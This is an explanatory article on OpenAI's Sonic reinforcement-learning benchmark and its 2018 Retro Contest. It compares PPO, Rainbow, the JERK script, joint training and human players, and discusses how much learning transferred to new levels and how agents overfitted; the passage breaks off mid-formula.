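Nichol and colleagues tested five programs and four people on the Sonic benchmark. PPO, Rainbow and the scripted program JERK began each test level with no experience of other levels. The other two were versions of PPO and Rainbow that had first trained on all 47 training levels. That practice doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%, and even the best program scored less than half as many points as the people.

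| Player | Practice on the training levels | Benchmark score | Score at the end of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,488.8 ± 42.8 | 1,755.1 |
| JERK | None | 1,904.0 ± 21.9 | 2,306.8 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,748.6 ± 102.2 | 3,706.3 |
| Joint Rainbow | All 47 levels | 2,969.2 ± 170.2 | 3,704.2 |
| Joint PPO | All 47 levels | 3,127.9 ± 116.9 | 3,926.3 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438.2 ± 624.2 | |

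The programs' scores are averages over three runs. The margins are apparently standard deviations, which describe how much runs typically differed from the average. The last column covers only the end of the test, unlike the benchmark score.

PPO and Rainbow chose from the same seven button combinations and learned from the same modified reward, so the large difference between them comes mainly from how they learn. PPO's settings probably put it at a disadvantage. It collected 8,192 timesteps before each round of learning, went over that batch four times and then discarded it. A million timesteps provide only 122 batches, so PPO adjusted its network fewer than 500 times on each level. Rainbow kept its last 500,000 timesteps in memory, half of the test, and could learn from the same lucky jump repeatedly.

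### A script that ignores the screen

JERK has no neural network. It only records which buttons it pressed and what reward followed. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between exploring and replaying an earlier success. Once it has something to replay, the probability of replaying is

0.25 + *T*/1,000,000,

where *T* is the number of timesteps it has used so far. The probability starts at 25%, reaches 75% halfway through the test, and is 100% for the last quarter.

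When JERK explores, it follows a fixed routine:

1. It runs right for 100 timesteps, about 6.7 seconds. At random moments it jumps, holding the button for four timesteps each time.
2. If those 100 timesteps brought no increase in total reward, it goes left for 70 timesteps, jumping periodically.
3. It repeats this until the episode ends. It then finds the moment when the total reward was highest and stores all the button presses up to that point, together with the reward.

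When JERK replays, it picks the stored sequence with the highest average reward, presses the same buttons, does nothing for the rest of the episode, and then updates the sequence's average. Suppose a sequence earned 3,600 points when JERK discovered it, but on the first replay a late button press sends Sonic into an enemy after only 900 points. The average falls to (3,600 + 900)/2 = 2,250. If another sequence averages 2,500, JERK will replay that one next. This averaging favors sequences that still work when some presses are a frame late. The Brute, the similar program for Atari games, had relied on a game playing out identically every time.

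JERK scored 28% more than PPO and beat it on 7 of the 11 levels. On Hydrocity, Metropolis and Star Light, it also beat Rainbow and both programs that had practiced on other levels. In Hydrocity, every run of Rainbow, with or without earlier practice, ended at exactly 867.2 points, less than a tenth of the way through the level. JERK was scoring 3,895.5 there by the end, perhaps because its routine of backing up and trying again got it past an obstacle that stopped Rainbow.

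An agent can therefore earn about 1,900 points on this benchmark without recognizing any objects, so a score in that range is not evidence that it has learned to interpret the screen. But JERK relied on its programmers' knowledge that a Sonic level runs mostly to the right, that jumping gets past most obstacles, and that a stuck player should back up. PPO had to learn all of this from experience on every level. Nichol and colleagues attribute JERK's advantage to its tailored exploration and perfect memory.

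The picture can even handicap an untrained network. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Human-level but not human-like* that a deep reinforcement learning agent solved an unchanging game faster when it received only its own location instead of the full image. A network that starts from scratch has to learn which of the thousands of pixels matter, and it can do without most of them in a level that never changes. Researchers have since used similarly blind programs to check other benchmarks. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) proposes a controller for simulated walking that moves the robot's joints in a rhythm without measuring what the robot is doing.

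### One network for 47 levels

Nichol and colleagues gave PPO experience of other levels through *joint training*, in which a single network learns all the training levels at once. They ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, four for each level. Each copy calculated how the network's weights should change to improve play on its level. The algorithm averaged these changes and applied the result to the shared network, so every level had equal influence.

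This training took hundreds of millions of timesteps, and each hundred million equals about 77 days of continuous play. Nichol and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained network on each test level for the usual million timesteps. Everything else was the same as for PPO from scratch, so any difference in score comes from the starting weights.

Joint Rainbow used 32 graphics processors, each running eight copies of the game. Each copy loaded a random training level at the start of every episode. Each processor stored the experience from its own eight games. For every update, it sampled 256 of the stored timesteps and averaged the resulting changes to the network with those from the other 31 processors.

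Rainbow had done much better than PPO when both were trained from scratch, so Nichol and colleagues were surprised that joint Rainbow did not beat joint PPO. One possible reason is that joint Rainbow had learned less during joint training. By the end, it averaged 3,151.7 points on the training levels, compared with 5,083.6 for joint PPO.

OpenAI also tried a version of Reptile, a *meta-learning* method that trains a network specifically to learn new tasks quickly, but it did worse than joint training. Reptile picks one task, trains a copy of the network on it for several steps, and then moves the original weights part of the way toward the copy's (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018, *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*). If a weight is 0.20 in the original and 0.60 in the copy, and Reptile moves it a quarter of the way, the new value is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30. After many tasks, the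 weights should reach a point where a little more training is enough for any of those tasks. Joint training instead looks for weights that already do well on average across all the tasks.

Reptile worked well for recognizing images from a few examples, but its inventors had already reported negative results in reinforcement learning, where joint training was hard to beat. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Abbeel and James, 2022) later compared the two methods on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents were trained on up to 10,000 levels, then fine-tuned on 20 new ones. Those pretrained with joint training learned the new levels faster and ended with higher scores than those pretrained with Reptile.

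### How large was the transfer?

In its announcement, OpenAI emphasized that practice on the training levels had nearly doubled PPO's score and said that transfer learning can have "a large and reliable effect". In the technical paper, it said that the best results with transfer were not much better than the best without it. Both statements are correct, because the first compares joint PPO with PPO that had no practice, while the second compares it with the best program that had none.

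Practice on the training levels raised PPO's score by 110%, but PPO from scratch was the weakest program in the test, behind even the blind script. Joint PPO scored only 14% more than Rainbow from scratch, so hundreds of millions of timesteps of extra practice improved PPO's score little more than switching to Rainbow would have. Joint training raised Rainbow's own score by just 8%.

These gains came mainly from a faster start. By the end of the test, joint PPO's lead over Rainbow had shrunk to 6%, and joint Rainbow had no lead over ordinary Rainbow. PPO from scratch never caught up, and joint PPO was still scoring 124% higher at the end.

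The scores for individual levels show how uneven the benefit was.

| Test level | PPO | Rainbow | Joint PPO | Joint PPO minus Rainbow | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Hill, Act 2 | 2,478 | 6,332 | 8,769 | +2,437 | 8,166 |
| Hill Top, Act 2 | 2,408 | 2,848 | 4,290 | +1,442 | 8,601 |
| Spring Yard, Act 1 | 564 | 1,788 | 2,993 | +1,205 | 6,744 |
| Scrap Brain, Act 1 | 1,162 | 879 | 1,635 | +756 | 6,414 |
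| Hydrocity, Act 1 | 623 | 886 | 1,250 | +364 | 7,146 |
| Metropolis, Act 3 | 1,008 | 1,178 | 1,410 | +232 | 6,005 |
| Flying Battery, Act 2 | 1,106 | 1,658 | 1,513 | −145 | 6,022 |
| Lava Reef, Act 1 | 886 | 2,624 | 2,409 | −215 | 6,706 |
| Angel Island, Act 2 | 1,491 | 3,576 | 3,283 | −293 | 8,758 |
| Casino Night, Act 2 | 2,518 | 6,045 | 5,410 | −635 | 8,662 |
| Star Light, Act 3 | 2,134 | 2,422 | 1,445 | −977 | 8,597 |

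Joint PPO beat Rainbow on only 6 of the 11 levels. Its lead totals 4,171 points across all 11, and 2,437 of those (58%) came from Green Hill. On the other ten levels, its average was only 7% higher than Rainbow's. The 58% somewhat overstates how much the lead depends on Green Hill, since joint PPO also made large gains on Hill Top and Spring Yard that its losses elsewhere canceled out. But with so few test levels, a different random choice of levels could easily have changed the size of the lead or even put Rainbow ahead.

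Practice on other levels helped Joint PPO on the Green Hill test act. Its average score over the test was almost as high as its final score of 8,921, so it must have played well from nearly the beginning. It had practiced on the zone's other two acts and averaged 9,879 on one of them. But playing well on one act did not always carry over to another in the same zone. Joint PPO averaged 9,307 on Spring Yard Act 2 in training but only 2,993 on Act 1 in the test.

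On Star Light, joint PPO at first did worse than PPO trained from scratch, even though it had become fairly good at the zone's other two acts. This is negative transfer, but by the end of the test joint PPO was slightly ahead.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If the margins are standard deviations, joint PPO's 379-point lead over Rainbow is about four times its standard error (how much the lead would typically vary if OpenAI repeated the experiment). Joint Rainbow's 221-point lead over Rainbow is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence of any transfer. Three-quarters of that lead comes from Casino Night, and Rainbow's runs varied widely on that level.

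Three runs are also too few to estimate the margins well. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks and found that the results often did not form a bell curve. On one task, about 30% of the runs failed, and their results fell outside one standard deviation of the average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that comparing only average scores on an Atari benchmark could lead to substantially different conclusions than a fuller statistical analysis. This uncertainty doesn't matter much for PPO, because its score doubled, but it could for Rainbow, which gained 8%.

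### When more training stopped helping

Nichol and colleagues also measured how the benefit changed during joint training. At intervals they took a copy of the PPO network, fine-tuned it on the test levels, and recorded its score. For roughly the first 50 million timesteps, scores rose on both the training and test levels. After that, training scores kept rising but test scores stopped.

Nichol and colleagues interpret this as the point where the network began to overfit. Fifty million timesteps over 47 levels is a little more than a million per level, about as much practice as an agent gets on each test level. Until then, the network was apparently still learning things that helped on other levels, such as how to get over common obstacles, but what it learned afterward helped only on the training levels. The extra training widened the gap in performance between training levels and new ones,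 but it did not noticeably harm play on the new ones.

Zero-shot scores leveled off much sooner, after the first few million timesteps. Further training, up to 50 million timesteps, made the network a better starting point for learning a new level but not much better at playing one on the first attempt.

Joint PPO's low test scores reflect both overfitting and the difficulty of learning Sonic at all, because it had not mastered the training levels either. It averaged 5,083.6 points on them, about half of the maximum, over the last ten episodes on each level in two runs. On nine of the 47 levels it averaged more than 9,000, so it regularly reached the finish line. On 16 levels it averaged less than 3,000, so it usually got no more than a third of the way. Even if everything it had learned had carried over perfectly, it would probably have had only mediocre scores on new levels before fine-tuning.

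### Why did people do so much better?

For the human baseline, four people practiced on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour. They averaged 7,438.2 points, almost 2.4 times as many as joint PPO. Joint PPO beat them only on Green Hill.

The programs had much more practice than the people in this comparison. An hour is 54,000 timesteps, about 5% of what each program had on a test level. Joint PPO had also needed about 926 hours of game time before more joint training stopped helping, compared with the people's two hours. After a million timesteps on each test level, Joint PPO was still scoring only a little over half of the people's average during their hour.

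The people had an advantage in prior knowledge. They had seen falling objects, sharp spikes and closed doors all their lives, and Nichol and colleagues do not report whether any of them had played Sonic before. Four people are also too few to represent human players in general. The paper that introduced Reptile had made a similar point about prior knowledge, arguing that people adapt skills they already have rather than learn a new game from scratch. Joint training on 47 Sonic levels was an attempt to give an agent such skills.

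In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge matters. They built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed the game's appearance in ways that made different kinds of prior knowledge useless, but kept the layout, goal and shortest route the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

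| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangerous objects look pleasant, useful ones look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
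| All of this visual knowledge made useless | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key or a spike is helped players, but less than the more general expectations that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the hardest version, where players could not use their prior knowledge, they wandered almost at random, and many gave up. Several of those who finished said they could do so only by memorizing the game, which is the kind of learning JERK relies on.

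Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too difficult for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space had no significant effect on the agent, which started without such knowledge. But it took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network processes every part of the image in the same way.

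These experiments explain part of the human advantage in Sonic. The designers made the game for people, so spikes look sharp and springs look bouncy. Dubey and colleagues add that experienced players expect to make progress by moving up and to the right, which works in most Sonic levels. But they did not test Sonic, and people needed only about 20 minutes to finish even the hardest version of their own game. Those players still knew how gravity works and what the arrow keys do, and they may also learn faster than the algorithms.

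Another experiment suggests that knowledge of specific objects is not always important. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) blurred the birds, fish and other animals in the Atari game Frostbite so that players could not recognize them. First-episode scores did not change significantly, averaging 417 points with the blurred picture and 356 with the normal one. Reading the instruction manual first raised the average to 1,848. Birds in Frostbite push the player around, which players would be unlikely to guess from their knowledge of real birds, so learning the rules helped more than recognizing the animals.

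More recent AI systems that start with broad knowledge have closed much of the gap with people in learning speed. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared people with large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both played unfamiliar grid games in which an object's color gave no clue to what it did, but the models received the screen as text, along with some general hints about such games. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, while deep reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch needed orders of magnitude more. People still solved more levels, 75% compared with 65% for the best model.

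## Who won the contest, and what did the ranking show about transfer?

A team called Dharmaraja won OpenAI's contest with 4,692 points. It used a version of joint PPO, which had also been the best of OpenAI's own programs on the Sonic benchmark. Practice on other levels gave some of the best agents a head start, but the runner-up, a team called mistake, finished only about 5% behind without using the training levels.

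### How OpenAI ran the contest

The contest ran from April 5 to June 5, 2018. Contestants could train their agents on any games or data for any length of time, or write a script that needed no training. They submitted their agents as Docker containers, which OpenAI ran itself, so contestants never had a copy of the test levels to practice on.

The test kept the Sonic benchmark's limit of one million timesteps per level and added a limit on computing time. The rules, quoted in *openAI的比赛retro contest的一些细节设置(Detail)*, gave each agent 12 hours per level, or about 43 milliseconds per timestep, on a machine with six processor cores and one Nvidia K80 graphics processor. The game took about 4 milliseconds of each timestep, leaving 39 for the agent to choose an action and learn from the result. An agent with a large network or a slow learning algorithm could run out of time before using its million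 timesteps, as the runner-up did.

According to OpenAI, 923 teams registered and 229 submitted at least one agent. OpenAI ran 4,448 evaluations, or about 19 for each team that submitted. After each evaluation, the team received a score and a video of its agent playing one of the levels.

### Overfitting to the leaderboard

During the contest, OpenAI ranked teams on five levels that it had made with a level editor and described as low-quality. No agent had trained on these levels before submission, but a team could still overfit to them by repeatedly submitting new versions and keeping the ones that scored well.

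One way this could happen was through luck. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of its agent that all have a true average of 4,000 points, and scores vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of 300. The best of the 20 will score about 4,560 on average. The team will probably think that its latest idea added 560 points, but on new levels that version will average 4,000 like the rest.

A team could also design its agent around what it saw in the videos. Ed Chen, a contestant with a background in machine learning but none in reinforcement learning, describes doing this in *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018). Chen spent most of the contest improving JERK, an OpenAI script that ignores the screen, and went through 20 numbered versions. In the one level he could watch, the script passed two crabs and a pair of spiked balls but got stuck at a spring, where Sonic ran back and forth until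 time ran out.

Several of Chen's best changes were unrelated to the spring. Making each run of jumps twice as long raised the best score from about 3,850 to 4,069. The original script also left Sonic standing still after replaying a stored button sequence. When Chen made Sonic keep running right instead, the best score rose to 4,308, and when he had the script resume its usual exploring, the best score reached 4,371.

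The changes Chen based on the video did not work as well. One version used a spin attack and finally got Sonic past the spring, but its overall score fell. Later, he noticed that Sonic wasted time pushing against obstacles near some moving blocks, so he made the script turn around when it stopped earning points. He also made it cancel its remaining jumps if the first ones lost ground. The best score with these changes was only 4,057. Chen thought they probably helped on the level he could see and hurt performance on the other four.

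Luck also affected Chen's choices, because he usually kept the version with the highest single score, a rule he later regretted. Two of his versions contained a spin attack he had programmed incorrectly, yet one of them scored 4,155, higher than any earlier version. He told readers to treat that result as luck.

Even so, a script that could not see the game did surprisingly well on the leaderboard. Another contestant, wassname, puts the median score at about 4,000 in *world-models-sonic-pytorch*, and Chen's best run beat that. A score around the median therefore did not show that an agent had learned to recognize anything on the screen.

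For the final ranking, OpenAI tested the latest submission from each of the top ten teams on 11 new levels made by skilled level designers. The teams had received no scores or videos from these levels, so they could not have adjusted their agents to them. OpenAI also ran every agent three times on each level, with different random delays to its button presses, which reduced the effect of a lucky run.

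OpenAI said the final ranking differed only slightly from the leaderboard. Dharmaraja was first in both. Students of Plato, which *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* places second on the leaderboard, finished fifth.

The scores changed more than the order did. The best leaderboard score was about 6,000, according to wassname, while the winner's final score was 4,692. The final levels may have been harder, but there is some evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop. Felix Yu, who came fifth on the leaderboard, scored a little over 4,000 there with his own version of joint PPO, and OpenAI's version scored 4,070 on the final levels. If the two programs were about equally good, the two sets of levels were about equally hard for joint PPO, and the leaders' advantage over it shrank from about 2,000 points to about 600. Yu's program differed from OpenAI's in several details, so the comparison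 is rough, but it suggests that much of the leaders' advantage was specific to the five leaderboard levels.

### The final scores

| Entry | Method | Practice on other levels | Final score | Lead over OpenAI's Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | Modified joint PPO | Yes | 4,692 | 1,194 |
| mistake | Modified Rainbow | No | 4,446 | 948 |
| aborg | Modified joint PPO | Yes | 4,430 | 932 |
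| whatever | — | — | 4,274 | 776 |
| Students of Plato | Tuned Rainbow | No | 4,269 | 771 |
| OpenAI's joint PPO | | Yes | 4,070 | 572 |
| OpenAI's joint Rainbow | | Yes | 3,843 | 345 |
| OpenAI's Rainbow | | No | 3,498 | 0 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the Sonic benchmark, because the levels were different. OpenAI's three programs each scored 27% to 30% higher on the contest levels than on the benchmark's 11 test levels. Joint PPO's score, for example, rose from 3,128 to 4,070 without any improvement in the method. On the contest levels, the winner beat joint PPO by 622 points, or 15%.

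Comparisons with people have the same problem. The human average of 7,438 comes from the benchmark levels, and OpenAI's results include no human score for the contest levels. The winning agent's score was 63% of that average, but this doesn't mean it played 63% as well as a person, because people might also have found the contest levels easier.

An agent with earlier practice has its largest advantage at the start of the test, so it also matters whether the scores cover the whole test or only the end. OpenAI called 4,692 the top performance "after training", which could mean at the end of the test. But Dylan Djian, another contestant, says in *World Models applied to Sonic* (2018) that the results were averages over the million timesteps, as in the benchmark.

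The results of OpenAI's own programs also show that the final scores almost certainly include the early episodes. On the benchmark, joint PPO beat plain Rainbow by 14% over the whole test and by 6% at the end, while joint Rainbow beat plain Rainbow by 8% over the whole test and not at all at the end. On the contest levels, the two leads were 16% and 10%, close to the whole-test figures.

### How the winner changed joint PPO

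Dharmaraja had six members, from Alibaba's search department and Nanjing University. OpenAI lists three changes the team made to joint PPO. The first was to give the network color images instead of grayscale ones.

The second was to let the agent choose from more button combinations. According to Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How We Won OpenAI's Retro Contest*, a summary of the team's account, the team added three to OpenAI's seven: pressing nothing, jumping while holding left, and jumping while holding right. With OpenAI's list, the agent had to let go of the direction button to jump.

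The third change was an extra reward for reaching new places. The team's program had only the screen to detect them, so it reduced each image to a *perceptual hash*, a short code that is the same for images that look nearly alike, and rewarded the agent whenever a new code appeared. On the detour in Labyrinth Act 2, for example, an agent could now earn rewards along the way as new scenery came onto the screen.

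The team trained one network on all 58 levels of the three Sonic games, including the benchmark's 11 test levels, because OpenAI would be testing on new levels. After about 1.2 billion frames, this network, Model A, averaged about 5,500 points on its training levels.

Dharmaraja then tried to improve on Model A by making 58 copies and training each on a single level, with extra rewards for collecting coins and reaching new positions and a penalty for dying. These specialists averaged about 7,000. The team combined them back into a single network, Model C, using DeepMimic, a method in which a network learns by imitating examples. Model C averaged about 7,300 on the training levels.

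But the team submitted Model A because, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer, its members worried about how reliably Model C would play on new levels. The worry was reasonable, since a network that has learned to imitate 58 specialists may mostly have learned 58 particular routes. Still, the final test included only Model A, so it did not show whether Model C would have done worse.

The team tried two other ideas, and both failed. YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in an image, was too slow for the game. Learning from recordings of expert players failed because there were too few recordings to cover so many possible button combinations.

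### How second and third place did it

Team mistake consisted of Peng Xu and Qiaoling Zhong, two graduate students at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. They started with OpenAI's Rainbow program and an untrained network, and made three changes:

- **More suitable multi-step rewards.** Instead of Rainbow's usual three timesteps, Xu and Zhong added up rewards over a number of timesteps that worked better in Sonic.
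- **A deeper network.** They added another layer to the part that processes the image. This made training slower but improved the results.
- **Fresher targets.** Rainbow calculates its training targets with an older copy of its network, which it replaces at regular intervals. Xu and Zhong replaced the copy more often, so what the agent had just learned affected its targets sooner.

The students also tried joint training, but it made their agent worse. Their final agent was so slow that it reached the 12-hour limit before finishing its million timesteps. Because it was still learning, it probably missed some of its best episodes, so the time limit may account for part of the 246-point gap between it and the winner.

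Alexandre Borghi, a research engineer in Britain, took third place as the one-person team aborg. He used joint PPO, added training levels from the Sonic games for two other consoles, the Master System and the Game Boy Advance, and changed the design of the network.

Borghi also improved how his agent moved from training levels to test levels. He noticed that its scores were unstable and sometimes fell during the first 150,000 timesteps on a new level. The first rounds of further training could damage useful skills the network had already learned. Borghi adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, until the problem went away. Because the score was an average over the whole test, a bad start lasting 15% of it would have lowered his score substantially.

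Some of Borghi's ideas did not help, including different optimizers (the procedures that calculate each update), a compact image-recognition network called MobileNetV2, and color images. The winner used color, so color may help only in combination with other changes, or it may have contributed little to the winner's lead. It is hard to tell which changes mattered because the final test compared complete programs.

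### Specialists for every zone

OpenAI also gave prizes for the best write-ups. It awarded second prize to Oleg Mürk, who had experimented with exploration and with combining several policies into one, and third prize to Yu, whose agent used a different network for each Sonic zone.

Yu began with ordinary joint PPO. Like OpenAI, he found that joint training eventually stopped improving performance on new levels, but after about 20 million timesteps instead of 50 million. He used a network from around the 30-million mark, which raised his leaderboard score from about 3,200 for PPO without joint training to a little over 4,000.

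Yu then made 27 copies of this network, one for each zone in the training set, and trained each copy for another million timesteps on its zone's levels. He also trained an image classifier that recognized the zones with more than 99% accuracy. On each test level, he used the classifier to find the most similar training zone from some images of the level. The agent started with that zone's copy and continued to learn as usual. Yu's leaderboard score rose to about 5,500.

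The 1,500-point improvement seems to be a large gain from experience of other levels. It relied on test levels that looked like the original zones, so the agent could use what it knew about particular enemies, obstacles and moves. The same approach would help little in a zone with unfamiliar scenery. Yu also tried the approach only in the last few days of the contest and measured it on the five leaderboard levels. He had seen scores for the same agent vary by as much as 1,000 points in either direction, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

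### A more ambitious approach that failed

Djian won first prize for his write-up, although his agent scored only about 1,800. He used a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen next in a game. In his version, one part compressed each picture into 200 numbers, another predicted how those numbers would change after an action, and a small controller used both to choose which buttons to press. The idea was that an agent that had learned how Sonic's world works could use that knowledge on any level.

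Djian trained the first two parts on recordings of people playing, because JERK got stuck so often that its recordings showed the same few places. For the controller, he used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many slightly different controllers and builds the next generation from the best ones. He had time for about 80 generations before he submitted the agent, compared with more than 1,000 in the research he was following. To save time, he also ended attempts that had stopped earning points, which he believed discouraged Sonic from turning back to explore.

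wassname independently tried a similar design and scored 2,337, which was good for about 149th place. The author added a curiosity reward for finding things that the world model could still learn from. But the agent tended to stand still until the model had learned everything it could from one picture, then stroll a little way and stop again. Wassname noted that an agent could get the same score by running right and jumping occasionally.

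Neither attempt was a fair test of world models, because Djian had been working on the contest for less than a month and both contestants had far less computing power than a research laboratory. But the attempts show why tuning an existing algorithm was the safer choice in a two-month contest. Yu came to the same conclusion afterward, when he learned that adjusting two settings of OpenAI's Rainbow program was enough to score about 6,000 on the leaderboard.

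### Was transfer really weak?

The best evidence that transfer was weak is that two of the top five teams beat all of OpenAI's programs without any practice on other levels. Xu and Zhong modified Rainbow and gained 948 points over the original. Students of Plato gained 771, and *OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* reports that they only tuned Rainbow's settings. OpenAI's joint PPO, which had practiced on other levels, beat the same Rainbow program by only 572.

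However, the 572 points probably understate what joint PPO gained from practice, because they compare PPO with practice to Rainbow without it, and PPO without practice did much worse than Rainbow on the benchmark. OpenAI's results don't include a score for PPO without practice on the contest levels, which would be needed to measure transfer alone, but Yu's leaderboard scores offer a substitute. His PPO agent gained at least 800 points from joint training, about the same as the other teams gained from tuning Rainbow.

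Yu's gain of about a quarter was far smaller than the doubling OpenAI had reported for PPO on the benchmark, perhaps because his PPO agent was better to begin with. The apparent benefit of transfer depends heavily on the quality of the agent that learns from scratch. If researchers tune that agent poorly, earlier training will seem more valuable than it is.

The evidence that joint training helped Rainbow is mixed. OpenAI's joint Rainbow scored 345 points more than ordinary Rainbow on the contest levels, a gain of 10%. But the team mistake found that joint training lowered its scores, and when Yu tried it, his score fell from about 4,000 to about 2,000. Yu suspected that because a trained agent plays fairly well from the start, its memory of past experience fills up with similar, successful attempts, and it sees too few alternatives. When he forced the agent to take more random actions, it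 improved considerably but still did no better than an agent with no prior training.

Yu's joint Rainbow had also trained for only two million timesteps, or about 43,000 per training level. OpenAI had used 32 graphics processors for its version. The failures show that it was hard to give Rainbow useful experience with a contestant's resources, but they are weak evidence that such experience would not have helped.

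OpenAI's learning curves show that the winner and aborg, which both used transfer, began the test levels at similar scores, well above mistake's. Yet mistake, which had not practiced on other levels, averaged 16 points more than aborg over the test. To offset its slow start, it must have scored above aborg's average later in the test. In that case, aborg's practice on dozens of other levels gave it a head start that an agent without such practice could make up in less than a million timesteps.

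The head start still had value. In a shorter test, aborg would probably have beaten mistake easily, and in a zero-shot test an untrained Rainbow agent could only have played randomly. The contest allowed enough practice for a good learner to catch up, so its results are weak evidence of which agent would have been better on a first attempt.

It is also unclear how much of Dharmaraja's victory was due to transfer. Dharmaraja beat OpenAI's joint PPO by 622 points, but joint PPO had also practiced on other levels. Dharmaraja had trained on more levels, but it had also changed the images, buttons and rewards. Running the winning program on the same 11 levels with an untrained network would have tested the effect of transfer directly, but the contest had no such entry.

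### How reliable was the order?

Some of the gaps between teams were too small to show which team was better. Nichol and colleagues reported how much each program's score varied between runs on OpenAI's benchmark. If the finalists' scores varied about as much as those of Rainbow and joint PPO, the measured difference between two teams would typically be off by about 90 points. The gaps between second and third place (16 points) and between fourth and fifth (5 points) are far smaller than that, but Dharmaraja's 246-point lead over the second-place team, mistake, was probably real.

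Yu's experience suggests that first place was not completely secure. He saw leaderboard scores swing by up to 1,000 points between single evaluations on five levels. A final score averaged 33 results, three on each of 11 levels, so chance should have affected it less. If the results varied independently, a 1,000-point swing on the leaderboard would correspond to one of about 390 points in the final test, which is more than the winner's lead. The typical error was smaller, because Yu was describing the largest swings.

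He also thought luck explained why the scores varied so much. On a difficult level, an agent that gets past an obstacle early on with a few lucky jumps can spend the remaining time practicing the rest of the level. An agent that stays stuck settles into a habit that earns a mediocre score.

Repeating the runs also could not correct for the choice of levels. As on the benchmark, one or two levels that suited a particular agent could have changed the order. The ranking is good evidence that agents with and without earlier practice could achieve similar scores, but weak evidence about which approach was better.

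### The second round

OpenAI was pleased that several of the best entries used transfer, and surprised that others were just tuned versions of its own programs. It took the success of the tuned versions as a sign of how much an algorithm's settings matter, especially Rainbow's. It also acknowledged that the best methods were not radically different from those it already knew to work.

In June 2018, OpenAI said it planned to hold another round within a few months, and hoped that more unusual approaches would succeed once people had time to think about the problem. That round apparently never took place. By 2020, OpenAI was promoting competitions based on other games, including Minecraft. The organizers of the Minecraft competition retrained the leading teams' agents from scratch, with the same strict limits on computing and practice for every team. The Sonic contest had not limited how long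 teams could train before submitting.

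## What had the agents learned instead of general skill?

After enough joint training, OpenAI's PPO agent kept improving on the 47 training levels but not on new ones. Nichol and colleagues measured this overfitting but did not examine what the network had learned. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 study by researchers from Google and MIT, examined similar agents trained on the same levels and found that they relied partly on the timer in the corner of the screen.

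### An agent that saw only the scoreboard

The Google and MIT researchers trained agents on the 47 levels until they earned about 5,000 points, then tested them on the other 11 without further training. They also made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Suppose an agent has a 0.40 probability of jumping. If blurring an enemy lowers that to 0.10, but blurring a patch of sky lowers it only to 0.39, the map highlights the enemy strongly and the sky hardly at all. In Sonic, the maps highlighted the timer and the clouds and textures in the background.

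The timer tracks progress because a level is the same in every episode. An agent that starts in the same place and plays roughly the same way each time will reach a particular pit at roughly the same time. If the pit comes up at 12 seconds, the agent can learn to jump when the timer shows 12 seconds without ever recognizing a pit, which doesn't help it on a new level. The background also tracks progress, since it slides left as Sonic runs right, and the position of a cloud shows how far he has come.

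A saliency map can show that an agent responds to the timer, but not whether the agent could play using the timer alone or whether relying on it does any harm. The researchers tested both. First they trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 points, about the same as OpenAI's joint PPO had averaged on the training levels while seeing the whole screen. The scoreboard also shows the player's score and number of rings, which may have helped the agent tell levels apart, but it shows no enemies, pits or platforms. A training score of 5,000 is therefore no evidence that an agent has learned to recognize them.

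The researchers then trained agents with a black rectangle covering only the scoreboard. They used two networks: NatureCNN, the small design from DQN, and IMPALA, which is deeper.

| Network | Test reward with scoreboard | Test reward without scoreboard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 11% |

Training runs varied with a standard deviation of 40 points, so the gains of 89 and 120 points from hiding the scoreboard are probably real. But agents that earned 5,000 points in training still earned no more than 1,250 on new levels, so hiding the scoreboard closed only 2% to 3% of the gap. That percentage is rough, because the test episodes apparently began at several places in each level, and an agent that starts halfway along has fewer points left to earn. Even so, the timer can explain only a small part of the failure.

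The background may explain more of the overfitting than the scoreboard does, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers hid the scoreboard but not the clouds and textures, so for Sonic the only evidence about the background comes from saliency maps.

### Why training leaves a misleading cue in place

To study the problem without Sonic's other complications, the researchers built a simple mathematical model. Let *s* be the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of all the objects, and let θ stand for a particular level. The agent observes

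*o* = *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*(*s*, θ)).

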